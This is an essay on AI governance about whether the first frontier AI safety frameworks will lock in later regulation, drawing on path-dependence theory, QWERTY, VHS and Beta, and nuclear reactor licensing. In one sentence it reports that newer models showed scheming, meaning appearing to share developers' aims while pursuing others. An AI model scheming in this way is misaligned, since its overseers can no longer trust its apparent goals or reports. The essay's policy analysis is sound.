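# Will the first AI safety frameworks lock in later rules? Path dependence in frontier AI regulation

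## What is the 2023–2024 safety framework design, and why might it stick?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first three between September 2023 and May 2024, voluntarily, with no statute to follow. The three have much the same structure. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities and, if the results reach a danger level it chose in advance, adds safeguards or holds the model back. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since drawn on this structure for their laws, and some people fear it will become fixed before anyone has tried a better one.

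A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.0 among its examples for March 2025, though newer models have long since overtaken all three. Lawmakers often identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Pre-deployment testing means looking for such abilities before customers or the public get the model.

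### Where the design came from

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The fullest early statement of the idea is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A company adopting such a policy would state which abilities it could not safely handle with its current protections, what protections would be enough, and how it would test for early signs of those abilities. It would also say whether it was prepared to pause if its protections lagged behind, and how outsiders could check all of this.

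METR's main example was biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would have to make sure that no user could get that help, and that nobody could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and remove its restrictions. If the developer could not stop users from getting that help, it would keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

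Part of the appeal was political. METR pitched the policies both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a conditional pause would take effect only if the tests found a danger. This argument depends on the tests being good, and METR admitted that the science behind them was very new.

Anthropic published on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, and credited ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano with the underlying framework. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for pathogens. It placed its own current model at level 2, defined level 3, and promised to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines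 and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could operate on its own, such as writing a simple computer worm. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. Anthropic described the whole exercise as "building the airplane while flying it", and the five tasks in the document were placeholders.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to write frameworks of this kind. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signatories. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each would set its own thresholds beyond which a severe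 risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it would stay below them, and in extreme cases not develop or deploy a model at all. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the first three frameworks and found that each included dangerous capability levels, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, and some form of oversight. By the time of its 2025 update, twelve companies had published a framework, and nine of them used capability thresholds.

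### One rule from start to finish

The easiest rule to understand is the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI planned to grade its models low, medium, high or critical in this category and three others: cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy.

1. *The test.* Undergraduates with some coursework in biology try to write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent. OpenAI compares how well they do with a search engine alone and with a search engine plus its model.
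2. *The threshold.* The model counts as "high" if it gives "meaningfully improved assistance" that enables anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, to create a CBRN threat. It also counts as "high" if it enables an expert to develop a novel one.
3. *The safeguard.* OpenAI does not deploy a "high" model until protections bring the remaining risk down to "medium". It might train the model to refuse, remove material from the training data or restrict access to trusted users, and it then runs the same evaluations on the protected version. It also hardens its security against theft. Development can go on in the meantime, since only a "critical" score stops that.
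4. *The decision.* A company team runs the tests and reports to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The group makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

Nobody outside the company has a vote. OpenAI promised audits by independent third parties, but its own advisory group, leadership or board would decide how often to hold them.

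The middle part of this rule is vague. The sample results in the document are blanks ("X% vs X%"), and it doesn't specify how much improvement is meaningful. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) reviewed early criticism of the frameworks. A central complaint was that reasonable observers could look at the same result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI would probably not have disputed this, since it called its own thresholds speculative and expected to keep refining them. Thresholds that provisional are reasonable in a first draft but less suitable for a legal standard.

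### Four features

Four features of this design matter most for what lawmakers later did with it.

The 2023–2024 frameworks are built around the single model. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's framework as covering severe risks from powerful capabilities "at the model level". Anthropic scheduled a new round of tests after every fourfold increase in a model's effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods). This was sensible in 2023 because dangerous abilities seemed most likely to arrive with the next big training run, and each run produced one distinct model to test.

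The frameworks' duties apply mainly at release. Announcing its policy, Anthropic (2023) compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. The comparison fitted the danger people mostly had in mind, misuse by an outsider, who normally needs access to the model first. But the early frameworks also included duties that didn't depend on release. Anthropic promised level 3 security before training a level 3 model, along with monitoring of its own staff's use, and OpenAI said it would halt development at "critical" risk. Still, OpenAI's first hard stop came at release, and the Seoul signatories' promise to test before release was unqualified.

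The thresholds centre on weapons. Anthropic named biological weapons as its first area of effort, and METR built its leading example on them. The case for this focus in 2023 was partly moral and partly practical. Nobody disputes that a pandemic weapon is a catastrophe, and some biologists had already argued that language models could remove barriers to making one. Experimenters could also measure a model's effect against an obvious baseline, people who have only a search engine. Again, the early documents were somewhat broader. OpenAI tracked persuasion, and all three companies looked at whether a model could act autonomously or speed up AI research.

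Finally, the developer itself writes the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides what to do. In 2023 the developers had the models and the people who knew how to test them, and METR wanted something that companies could adopt within months, without waiting for a regulator. It said that third-party audits and national regulation should come later.

### The worry, and the opposite danger

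The companies and METR hoped that regulators would learn from the frameworks. METR called them a "testbed" for later rules. Anthropic offered its policy as "useful inspiration to policymakers", and Dragan and colleagues hoped that sharing their approach would help others agree on standards. But METR did not think that regulation would or should simply copy the policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. In October 2023, METR reworded its post after readers worried that the post would seem to offer the policies as a substitute for regulation.

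The worry is that a legislature that wants a rule soon will still copy the one worked-out design available, including its early guesses as well as its good ideas. A statute is harder to amend than a company's framework because it takes a new majority rather than a board vote, and by then companies and regulators will have hired staff and built routines around the old version. Lock-in here means that a better design could exist by that point and still lose because switching would be too disruptive. One can hold this worry and still think that the frameworks were good work for 2023, or that a law based on them is better than no law.

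These flaws have already appeared in practice. In January 2025, Pistillo pointed out that OpenAI's newer models showed dangerous abilities outside its December 2023 framework, such as scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its obligations in California and the EU, credits METR's proposal and still sorts models into tiers by capability. This is good evidence that OpenAI inherited the early design, but it is poor evidence of lock-in, since the company may have kept the tiers because they work.

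The best-known official argument that early choices last is in the California report. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month in which he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. The report had three co-leads: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. (Cuéllar has since gone to work for a company with a stake in the matter: Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported the appointment in August 2026.)

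Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to argue that, for AI, "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". The internet's first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another, so the designers gave little weight to security. There were early warnings, including a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes from a single year. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that was supposed to count the machines on the network, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. When the network became a commercial technology with many more parties involved, the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

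The internet's history supports the general claim that early choices can be hard to undo, but it offers little evidence about whether an early AI statute would be. The thing that stuck was a technical architecture, and policy failed because nobody imposed security rules in time, not because somebody imposed the wrong rules and couldn't change them. Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that AI differs from the internet because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over deployment.

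Path dependence is also an argument against waiting to regulate. If early choices last, an early choice to leave AI unregulated could last too. Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term they borrow from an international scientific report on AI safety. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if abilities jump suddenly. They recommend acting early and keeping the rules adjustable, so that both a threshold's value and the metric it uses can be changed.

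Anthropic's own levels show how much delay waiting would have caused. In September 2023, level 3 described models that did not yet exist, and the company was still developing the biology tests for it. By May 2025, twenty months later, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues, who recount this decision, still described methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc" in the same report.

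## How can an early design outlast better ones?

In the 1980s, economists explained how an inferior technology could stay in use long after a better one appeared, and political scientists later applied the explanation to institutions and laws. The explanation, called path dependence, is that outcomes depend on earlier choices, including chance ones, and not only on the present merits of the options. The most famous example is the typewriter keyboard, though economists still disagree about whether it is a valid one.

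### Typists and typewriters

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why the top row of a computer keyboard spells QWERTYUIOP when nothing about computers requires it. David traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose writing machine jammed when the operator struck its metal typebars in quick succession. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, rearranging the letters by trial and error to reduce jams. In 1873 the mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over manufacturing, more or less finished the layout.

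QWERTY was not yet entrenched at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, so their makers could use more sensible layouts. One layout's home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. Typewriters and typists had to match, which he calls technical interrelatedness, so an office buying a machine cared which keyboard the available typists knew. The system also had economies of scale. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn the layout, which gave other offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. The investment was also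 hard to reverse. Typists could not easily switch layouts, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted.

David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. A few early reds make later reds more likely. If this feedback is strong enough, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%, but nobody can predict which colour.

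Paul David called it an open empirical question how much of the world works this way, but he was less careful about the keyboard itself. He wrote that competition had driven the industry into standardising on "the wrong system", and he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and a colleague, supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

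### A race between two designs

The economist W. Brian Arthur put the same idea into a model, which he first set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it, the paper took six years and 14 rewrites to reach publication as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

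In the model, two designs compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Each adopter picks whichever design is worth more to them at that moment and then keeps it. There are two types of adopter, equally common, with opposite tastes. Suppose the first type values design A at 10 and design B at 7, the second type values them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.5 to its value. This last assumption is what economists call increasing returns. The first type will choose B only if

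7 + 0.5 × (adopters of B) > 10 + 0.5 × (adopters of A),

which means that B has to lead by more than 6 adopters.

At first everyone chooses their own favourite, so the gap between A and B moves up and down like the lead of heads over tails in a series of coin tosses. Sooner or later chance puts one design seven adopters ahead. From then on both types choose it, and its lead only grows. If adopters who are indifferent stick with their favourite, reaching that lead takes 49 adopters on average, and each design is equally likely to win. If A begins just three adopters ahead, perhaps because it came out a few months earlier, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 10 in 14, or about 71%.

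Luck matters so much here because returns increase as a technology spreads. Arthur contrasts this with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the best dam sites. Technologies of that kind tend to share the market, and the accident of who chose first has no lasting effect.

So far neither design is better overall. Now suppose A has won and has 20 adopters, all of the first type for simplicity, when a new design C arrives that this type values at 14.

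| Design | Value with no earlier adopters | Value with 20 earlier adopters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| C | 14 | 24 |

C is better than A at any given number of adopters. But a newcomer chooses between A with its 20 adopters, worth 20, and C with none, worth 14. The newcomer picks A, which makes A worth 20.5 to the next one. C never gets its first user, even though each newcomer chooses sensibly.

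In Arthur's model, the value adopters get from a design is fixed when they choose it. With a shared standard, existing users usually also gain when others join. If everyone's payoff depends on the current number of users, the twenty users of A get 20 each now and would get 24 each if they all moved to C together. But nobody moves alone, because the first to leave would drop from 20 to about 14.

Small subsidies don't solve this. If a government pays each newcomer 5 to choose C, A still leads by 20 to 19. If it pays slightly more than 6, the first newcomer chooses C, and the next needs half a point less because C now has a user. After twelve converts, at a total cost of about 39, C matches A, and one more convert puts it ahead. Arthur concluded in 1983 that a small subsidy will not revive an excluded technology, while a large one may drive out the dominant one.

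He thought that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, rather than by luck. By the time those conditions change, users and their equipment have adjusted to it. His examples included the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of Britain's railways. This case is also the closest to the worry about AI safety frameworks, which were a reasonable response to the models of 2023.

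### Going first, and standardising too soon

Even people who all want to switch may stay where they are. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied cases where people can only move to a new standard gradually. The first to move bear most of the burden of incompatibility, so each would rather somebody else went first. Economists call the result excess inertia. In the example above, the early movers to C are worse off than before until twelve have moved, and they have no guarantee that the rest will follow.

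Farrell and Saloner also described the opposite error, excess momentum. New users may rush to a new standard without considering the harm to existing users, who are left with an incompatible product. So the survival of an old standard doesn't prove inertia, and users may switch quickly even when the switch does more harm than good.

The timing of a standard involves a similar trade-off. The American colour television system is another of Arthur's examples of a sound early choice that later became a burden. The Federal Communications Commission adopted it in 1953, after approving an incompatible system in 1950 and then dropping it. British and West German broadcasters began regular colour service only in 1967, with a newer system, PAL, which corrected colour errors familiar to American viewers. Americans had colour television thirteen years sooner but kept the weaker standard until analogue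 broadcasting ended, so it isn't obvious who did better.

In a 1987 essay, Paul David called governments "blind giants" because they have the most power over a standard early on, when they know the least about it. If they wait, they will learn more, but users may settle on a standard without them in the meantime.

A single official standard is only one way to get compatibility. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) compares four routes: leaving adopters to sort it out, negotiating in a standards organisation, following a leader, and using converters that let different designs work together. The routes differ in how likely they are to produce agreement, how long they take and how much room they leave for later innovation. Converters let a newcomer choose C without giving up all the benefits of A's user base.

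### Is QWERTY really worse?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis looked for the Navy study that David had cited. They tried the Navy's library, the Library of Congress and the National Archives before finding a copy at an organisation in Vermont. They described what they found in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), a short version of their 1990 article "The Fable of the Keys".

The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout, and their speed rose by 75%. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY, and their speed rose by only 28%. But the study compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak typists, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, had also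 probably run the experiment himself, according to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboards for the US government.

Strong's own study, from the 1950s, found the opposite. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to reach their old speed on the new layout. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY.

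This is good evidence that employers were right not to retrain their staff, but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should have learned in 1890, because Strong's typists already knew QWERTY. Studies of hand and finger movements avoid that problem, and they find differences of only a few percentage points between the layouts. QWERTY is probably not much worse, if it is worse at all, which makes the standard example of lock-in a poor one.

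Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used experimental markets to test whether people would stay with an inferior product. They found no case of this and concluded that the danger was mostly theoretical. But laboratory sessions are short, and participants haven't spent years learning to use the older product.

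### Three degrees, and one real mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis raise a broader objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They complain that economists use "path dependence" for three different things, and that the harmful one seems more plausible than it should because it shares a name with the harmless ones. They illustrate the difference with VHS and Beta, video recorder formats that competed in the 1970s and 1980s.

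In *first-degree* path dependence, the early choice lasts but does no harm. If VHS and Beta were equally good, VHS may have won by chance, and nobody was worse off as a result.

In *second-degree* path dependence, the early choice turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known at the time. If Beta had later proved far better, buyers might have regretted choosing VHS, but they would not have made a mistake given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis also allow for cases where people learn of something better but changing the institutions would cost too much.

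In *third-degree* path dependence, people knew of a better, feasible choice, either at the time or now, and still didn't make it. An example would be if everyone today preferred Beta enough to cover the cost of switching, but stayed with VHS only because everyone else had it.

Only the third degree is a remediable error, because only then could somebody have done better. Suppose that, in the earlier example, moving from A to C also costs each user 3 in retraining. If they all moved together, each would still end up with 21 instead of 20, so staying with A is a mistake they could fix by coordinating. If retraining costs 5, each would end up with 19, so staying with A is the right decision even though C is the better design. Someone who compares only the two designs cannot tell these cases apart.

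Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare in markets because somebody can usually make money by fixing them. A company that owned C could pay the first dozen newcomers the 39 or so it takes to win them over, and recover the money from later users. Beta's defeat fits this account fairly well. Sony began selling Betamax recorders in 1975 and had a near-monopoly in the United States for two years. RCA then brought out a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, twice as long as Sony's. By the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Beta there by more than two to one.

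This argument is persuasive for products, but it relies on somebody owning the better option and profiting from its success, and a better law has no owner.

### From markets to laws

David (1994) extended the theory to institutions in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'*, arguing that they last partly because they let people form matching expectations about what others will do, without anyone directing them. He also compared an organisation's internal codes and channels of information to durable machinery. If an agency has built its forms, databases and job descriptions around one rule, a new rule would make part of that investment worthless.

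The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, went further and argued that some government actions are almost impossible to reverse. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes the four features of politics that he thought responsible. One is collective action, since backing a reform is only worthwhile if enough other people back it too. Another is the density of institutions. Laws bind even people who would have preferred different ones, whereas shoppers can switch products. The people in charge can also use their authority to increase their own power, for instance by redrawing electoral districts. Finally, politics is complex and opaque, and voters have no equivalent of a profit figure for judging whether a policy is failing.

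Public pensions are an example of an early design that is hard to replace. In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a government wants workers to save for their own retirement instead, one generation has to pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. A country without a pension system could choose either arrangement without this cost. Once workers are paying for current pensioners, the cost of switching grows as more people retire with a claim on the system.

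But governments, unlike markets, can move everybody at once. Arthur's opening illustration was an island where drivers choose which side of the road to use. Once most cars keep left, no single driver can gain by keeping right. Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the government moved the whole country to the right in one day. Some 83% of voters had opposed the change in a referendum twelve years earlier. A legislature may therefore find the coordination problem easier to solve than a market does, provided that it can first assemble a majority. So Pierson's argument doesn't show that laws are always harder to change than products.

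Courts have less freedom of this kind, because they are supposed to follow their own past decisions. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* distinguishes three strands of the theory and applies them to judge-made law. In the increasing-returns strand, from economics, each decision that follows a precedent makes it safer and easier to follow the next time. In the evolutionary strand, from biology, long stable periods are broken by short bursts of change. The sequencing strand, from rational choice theory, is about the order in which options come up. Suppose one majority prefers X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. If the group votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the winner.

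Baseball's exemption from US antitrust law is a precedent that outlived its reasons. In 1922 the Supreme Court held that professional baseball was not interstate commerce, so federal antitrust law did not apply to it. The Court later refused to give boxing or football the same exemption. In 1972 it admitted that baseball's exemption was an aberration but kept it, partly because the sport had relied on it while developing, and left any change to Congress.

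Precedent may also make it harder to notice that a rule is outdated. *The Path Dependence of the Law* argues that a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the old rule again, and so is less likely to discover that conditions have changed. Regulators who work case by case can have the same problem. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* describes the US Federal Trade Commission's privacy enforcement as a kind of common law, in which each case adapts the last one and policy options gradually disappear.

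How hard a legal approach is to change depends heavily on what other people have built on it. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, Bell calls this embeddedness and asks how many other parts of the law depend on the approach. A definition that appears in one statute is easy to replace, but if ten other statutes refer to it, the legislature has to work out how the change would affect all of them.

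### Rules that change while staying in place

An old rule may stay on the books but no longer do what it used to. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), by the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, describes several ways this happens, three of which are useful here.

In layering, legislators add new rules without removing the old ones. Britain's Parliament did this to the House of Lords in 1958, when it allowed the appointment of members for life but left the hereditary members in their seats. Reformers often layer because they cannot get the old rules removed. The new rules may eventually matter more than the old ones, or they may only make the system more complicated.

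Drift is a change in a rule's effect that happens without new legislation, because the text stays the same while the world changes. The US federal minimum wage last rose in 2009, to $7.25 an hour. Prices rose by about half over the next sixteen years, so by 2025 the law protected workers much less. Drift is the obvious risk for a rule that contains a fixed technical threshold.

Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 mainly to deal with business monopolies, but judges soon used it against strikes, and in 1908 the Supreme Court applied it to a hatters' union that had organised a boycott. A broadly worded rule is easier to convert than a narrow one, which can be a reason to welcome vague wording or to fear it.

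This makes it harder to tell whether a design has become fixed. A law's effects may drift, or people may put it to a new use, while its wording stays the same, and its original core may survive many amendments.

### How to recognise lock-in

Since people use "lock-in" loosely, it helps to have a test. A design is locked in if all three of these are true:

1. *A better option is known.* Somebody can describe it and give evidence that it would work better. A general feeling that there must be something better is not enough.
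2. *Switching costs come from the earlier choice.* They would not exist, or would be much smaller, if the earlier choice had been different.
3. *Those costs explain why no switch happens.* Without them, the people who decide would probably change the design.

The first condition separates lock-in from mere persistence. Many old rules survive because they work, or because nobody has shown that an alternative would work better. QWERTY probably survives for one of these reasons, given what Liebowitz and Margolis found. Public pensions are harder to classify. Switching would clearly be costly, but economists disagree about whether individual savings accounts would be an improvement.

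The other two conditions distinguish lock-in from political defeat. Attempts to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 have failed because opponents had enough votes to stop them, not because Congress would have to undo years of investment in that figure. The veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024 was also a political defeat, since the state had no earlier law on frontier AI models to switch from. If an alternative would lose even if legislators were starting today with no rule in place, the earlier choice is not what is stopping it.

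The third condition is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing why something didn't happen. Sometimes the decision-makers give their reasons, as the Supreme Court did for baseball. But Congress could have ended the whole exemption at any time, and the team owners' lobbying may explain why it didn't better than the cost of switching does. Comparing places can also help. If places that never adopted the old design choose the new one, while places that adopted the old one keep it, switching costs are a more likely explanation. Both kinds of evidence matter for nuclear power, where some economists have claimed that historical accident left the industry with the wrong design, the light-water reactor.

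A design can meet all three conditions and still be worth keeping, as design A is when retraining costs 5. In that case, people could have avoided the problem only before the first choice, and only if someone had reason to expect it then.

Lock-in and political defeat can also overlap. Firms that make money from a rule, such as auditors, will lobby to keep it, and if they block a reform, the reform has been defeated politically. Their opposition counts towards lock-in only to the extent that the rule caused it.

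## Did reactor licensing lock out designs other than the light-water reactor?

More than 80% of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that this dominance owes more to history than to merit. If Cowan was right, and if American licensing rules then protected the light-water reactor, nuclear power would be a close precedent for the worry that the first AI safety frameworks will lock in later rules.

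A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. A coolant carries the heat away to make electricity, and in most designs a material called a moderator slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. "Heavy" water, which Canadian reactors use, contains a rarer form of hydrogen. Ordinary water is cheap and engineers know it well, but they have to keep it under high pressure to reach useful temperatures.

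The light-water reactor has three main alternatives. Gas-cooled reactors use carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant, usually with graphite as the moderator, and can run much hotter. Sodium-cooled fast reactors use liquid sodium and no moderator. They work at low pressure and can produce more fuel than they consume, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Molten-salt reactors also work at low pressure, and in some versions the uranium is dissolved in the salt, but the salt tends to corrode the pipes.

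Cowan argues that light-water technology got ahead early and stayed ahead. Many supporters of newer reactors make a separate claim, that licensing rules kept the alternatives out, and either claim could be true without the other.

### From submarines to power stations

Cowan begins with the US Navy. In the early 1950s Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, needed a reactor compact enough for a submarine. Westinghouse built a light-water reactor for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. General Electric built a sodium-cooled reactor for the *Seawolf*, but its steam system leaked, and the Navy soon replaced the reactor with a light-water one.

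The civilian programme built on this work. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, then had Rickover turn the design into a power station. The government wanted a working plant quickly because Britain and the Soviet Union were building their own. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957.

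Public money helped a great deal. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the AEC accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. It spent an average of about 40% of its research budget on power reactors. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. The Department of Energy estimates that this protection was worth at least as much up to 2005 as the AEC's entire civilian reactor research budget for 1954–1972, though it calls the estimate highly uncertain.

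The manufacturers then added their own subsidy. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon made similar offers. The two companies sold about a dozen plants this way and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. But the low prices persuaded utilities that nuclear power was competitive, and in 1966 and 1967 they ordered about fifty more plants on ordinary terms.

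The last step in Cowan's argument is that builders, suppliers and operators learned from each new light-water plant, which made the next one a safer purchase. This is an example of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light-water reactors had a decade's head start.

The sequence of events is well established, but it is harder to show that the wrong design won. Cowan wrote that light water "is considered inferior", but he was reporting the opinion of experts who were comparing a technology used in dozens of plants with others used in only a handful. If reactors improve with experience as much as Cowan thought, nobody can know how good the gas-cooled reactor would have become after fifty orders. The government also backed other designs. Three of the five experimental reactors in the AEC's 1954 development programme did not use light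 water.

### The rules came afterwards

The AEC issued its main licensing regulation, Part 50 of Title 10 of the federal code, in 1956. In 1971 it added the General Design Criteria, 55 requirements on matters such as fire protection, emergency cooling and the containment building. American utilities had by then been ordering light-water plants in large numbers for five years, so the criteria cannot explain why light-water reactors prevailed over other designs. The AEC based the criteria on what it had learned from approving those plants. They set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants "similar in design and location to plants for which construction permits have been issued".

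The same passage makes the criteria only guidance for other kinds of reactor, so a company with such a design does not need an exemption from them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, confirmed this in its *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2018).

But every applicant still has to submit "principal design criteria" for its plant. A company building a light-water reactor can start from the official list, whereas a company building anything else had to work out its own criteria and persuade the NRC that they were adequate. It also had to find out which of the other regulations applied, and request exemptions from those that applied but made no sense for its design. Kairos Power, a California company developing a salt-cooled reactor, filed one report on its design criteria and another on which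 regulations were relevant, as an NRC staff paper records. It did this before applying for a permit.

The 2018 guidance was meant to reduce this work. NRC staff went through all 55 criteria for two kinds of reactor, sodium-cooled and gas-cooled. For the gas-cooled type, they left 11 unchanged, dropped 16 as irrelevant, and reworded or merged the other 28. They also wrote new criteria, including some on sodium leaks and fires for sodium-cooled reactors.

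### Containment without a containment building

Criterion 16, on containment, shows how much can depend on the first design. It requires a water-cooled plant to have an essentially leak-tight barrier around the reactor.

In the most common type of light-water reactor, the water is at about 300°C and 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam at once. The fuel may then overheat and release radioactive material into the steam. The usual safeguard is a massive steel and concrete building that can hold both the pressure and the radioactivity. Licensing criteria specify how operators must cool the building, inspect it and test it for leaks.

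A pressure-tight building would add a lot of cost to a helium-cooled reactor that uses TRISO fuel, and would do much less good than at a light-water reactor. TRISO fuel consists of uranium grains, each sealed inside layers of carbon and ceramic to make a particle about a millimetre across. Those layers are supposed to trap the radioactive material even in an accident. Helium cannot flash into steam, and the core is designed to shed its heat without pumps.

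The NRC staff's version of Criterion 16 therefore calls for a "functional containment", any set of barriers, inside or outside the reactor, that together keep radioactivity from escaping. The test is the radiation dose a person at the edge of the site would receive. Fourteen other criteria, all about pressure-retaining containments, no longer apply.

In exchange, the applicant has to show "with a high degree of certainty" that the fuel particles will hold their contents, instead of showing that a building will hold pressure. That takes years of irradiation tests and close control of manufacturing. A conventional containment also protects the reactor from floods, aircraft and flying pieces of turbine, so the staff added two criteria for the ordinary building that would replace it.

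NRC staff had already raised functional containment with the commissioners in 1993 and 2003, and the commissioners had found it generally acceptable. They asked for detailed performance requirements, but the 2018 guidance still listed these among the questions the commissioners might need to decide. The NRC left a known alternative half-approved for a quarter of a century, which could be called lock-in, but it had little reason to hurry because no company applied to build a commercial gas-cooled plant in the United States during that time.

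### How long the repair took

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2013 | The NRC and the Department of Energy start work on substitute design criteria |
| April 2018 | The NRC publishes them as guidance |
| January 2019 | President Trump signs a law ordering a licensing rule suitable for any type of reactor |
| December 2023 | Kairos receives a permit for a test reactor |
| July 2024 | The ADVANCE Act becomes law |
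| October 2024 | The NRC publishes its proposed rule, Part 53 |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a general revision of NRC regulations |
| March 2026 | The NRC approves TerraPower's permit and publishes the final Part 53 |
| April 2026 | Part 53 takes effect |

The 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write a "technology-inclusive" rule (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The NRC beat the deadline by more than a year and a half, but the rule took effect seven years and three months after the law was enacted.

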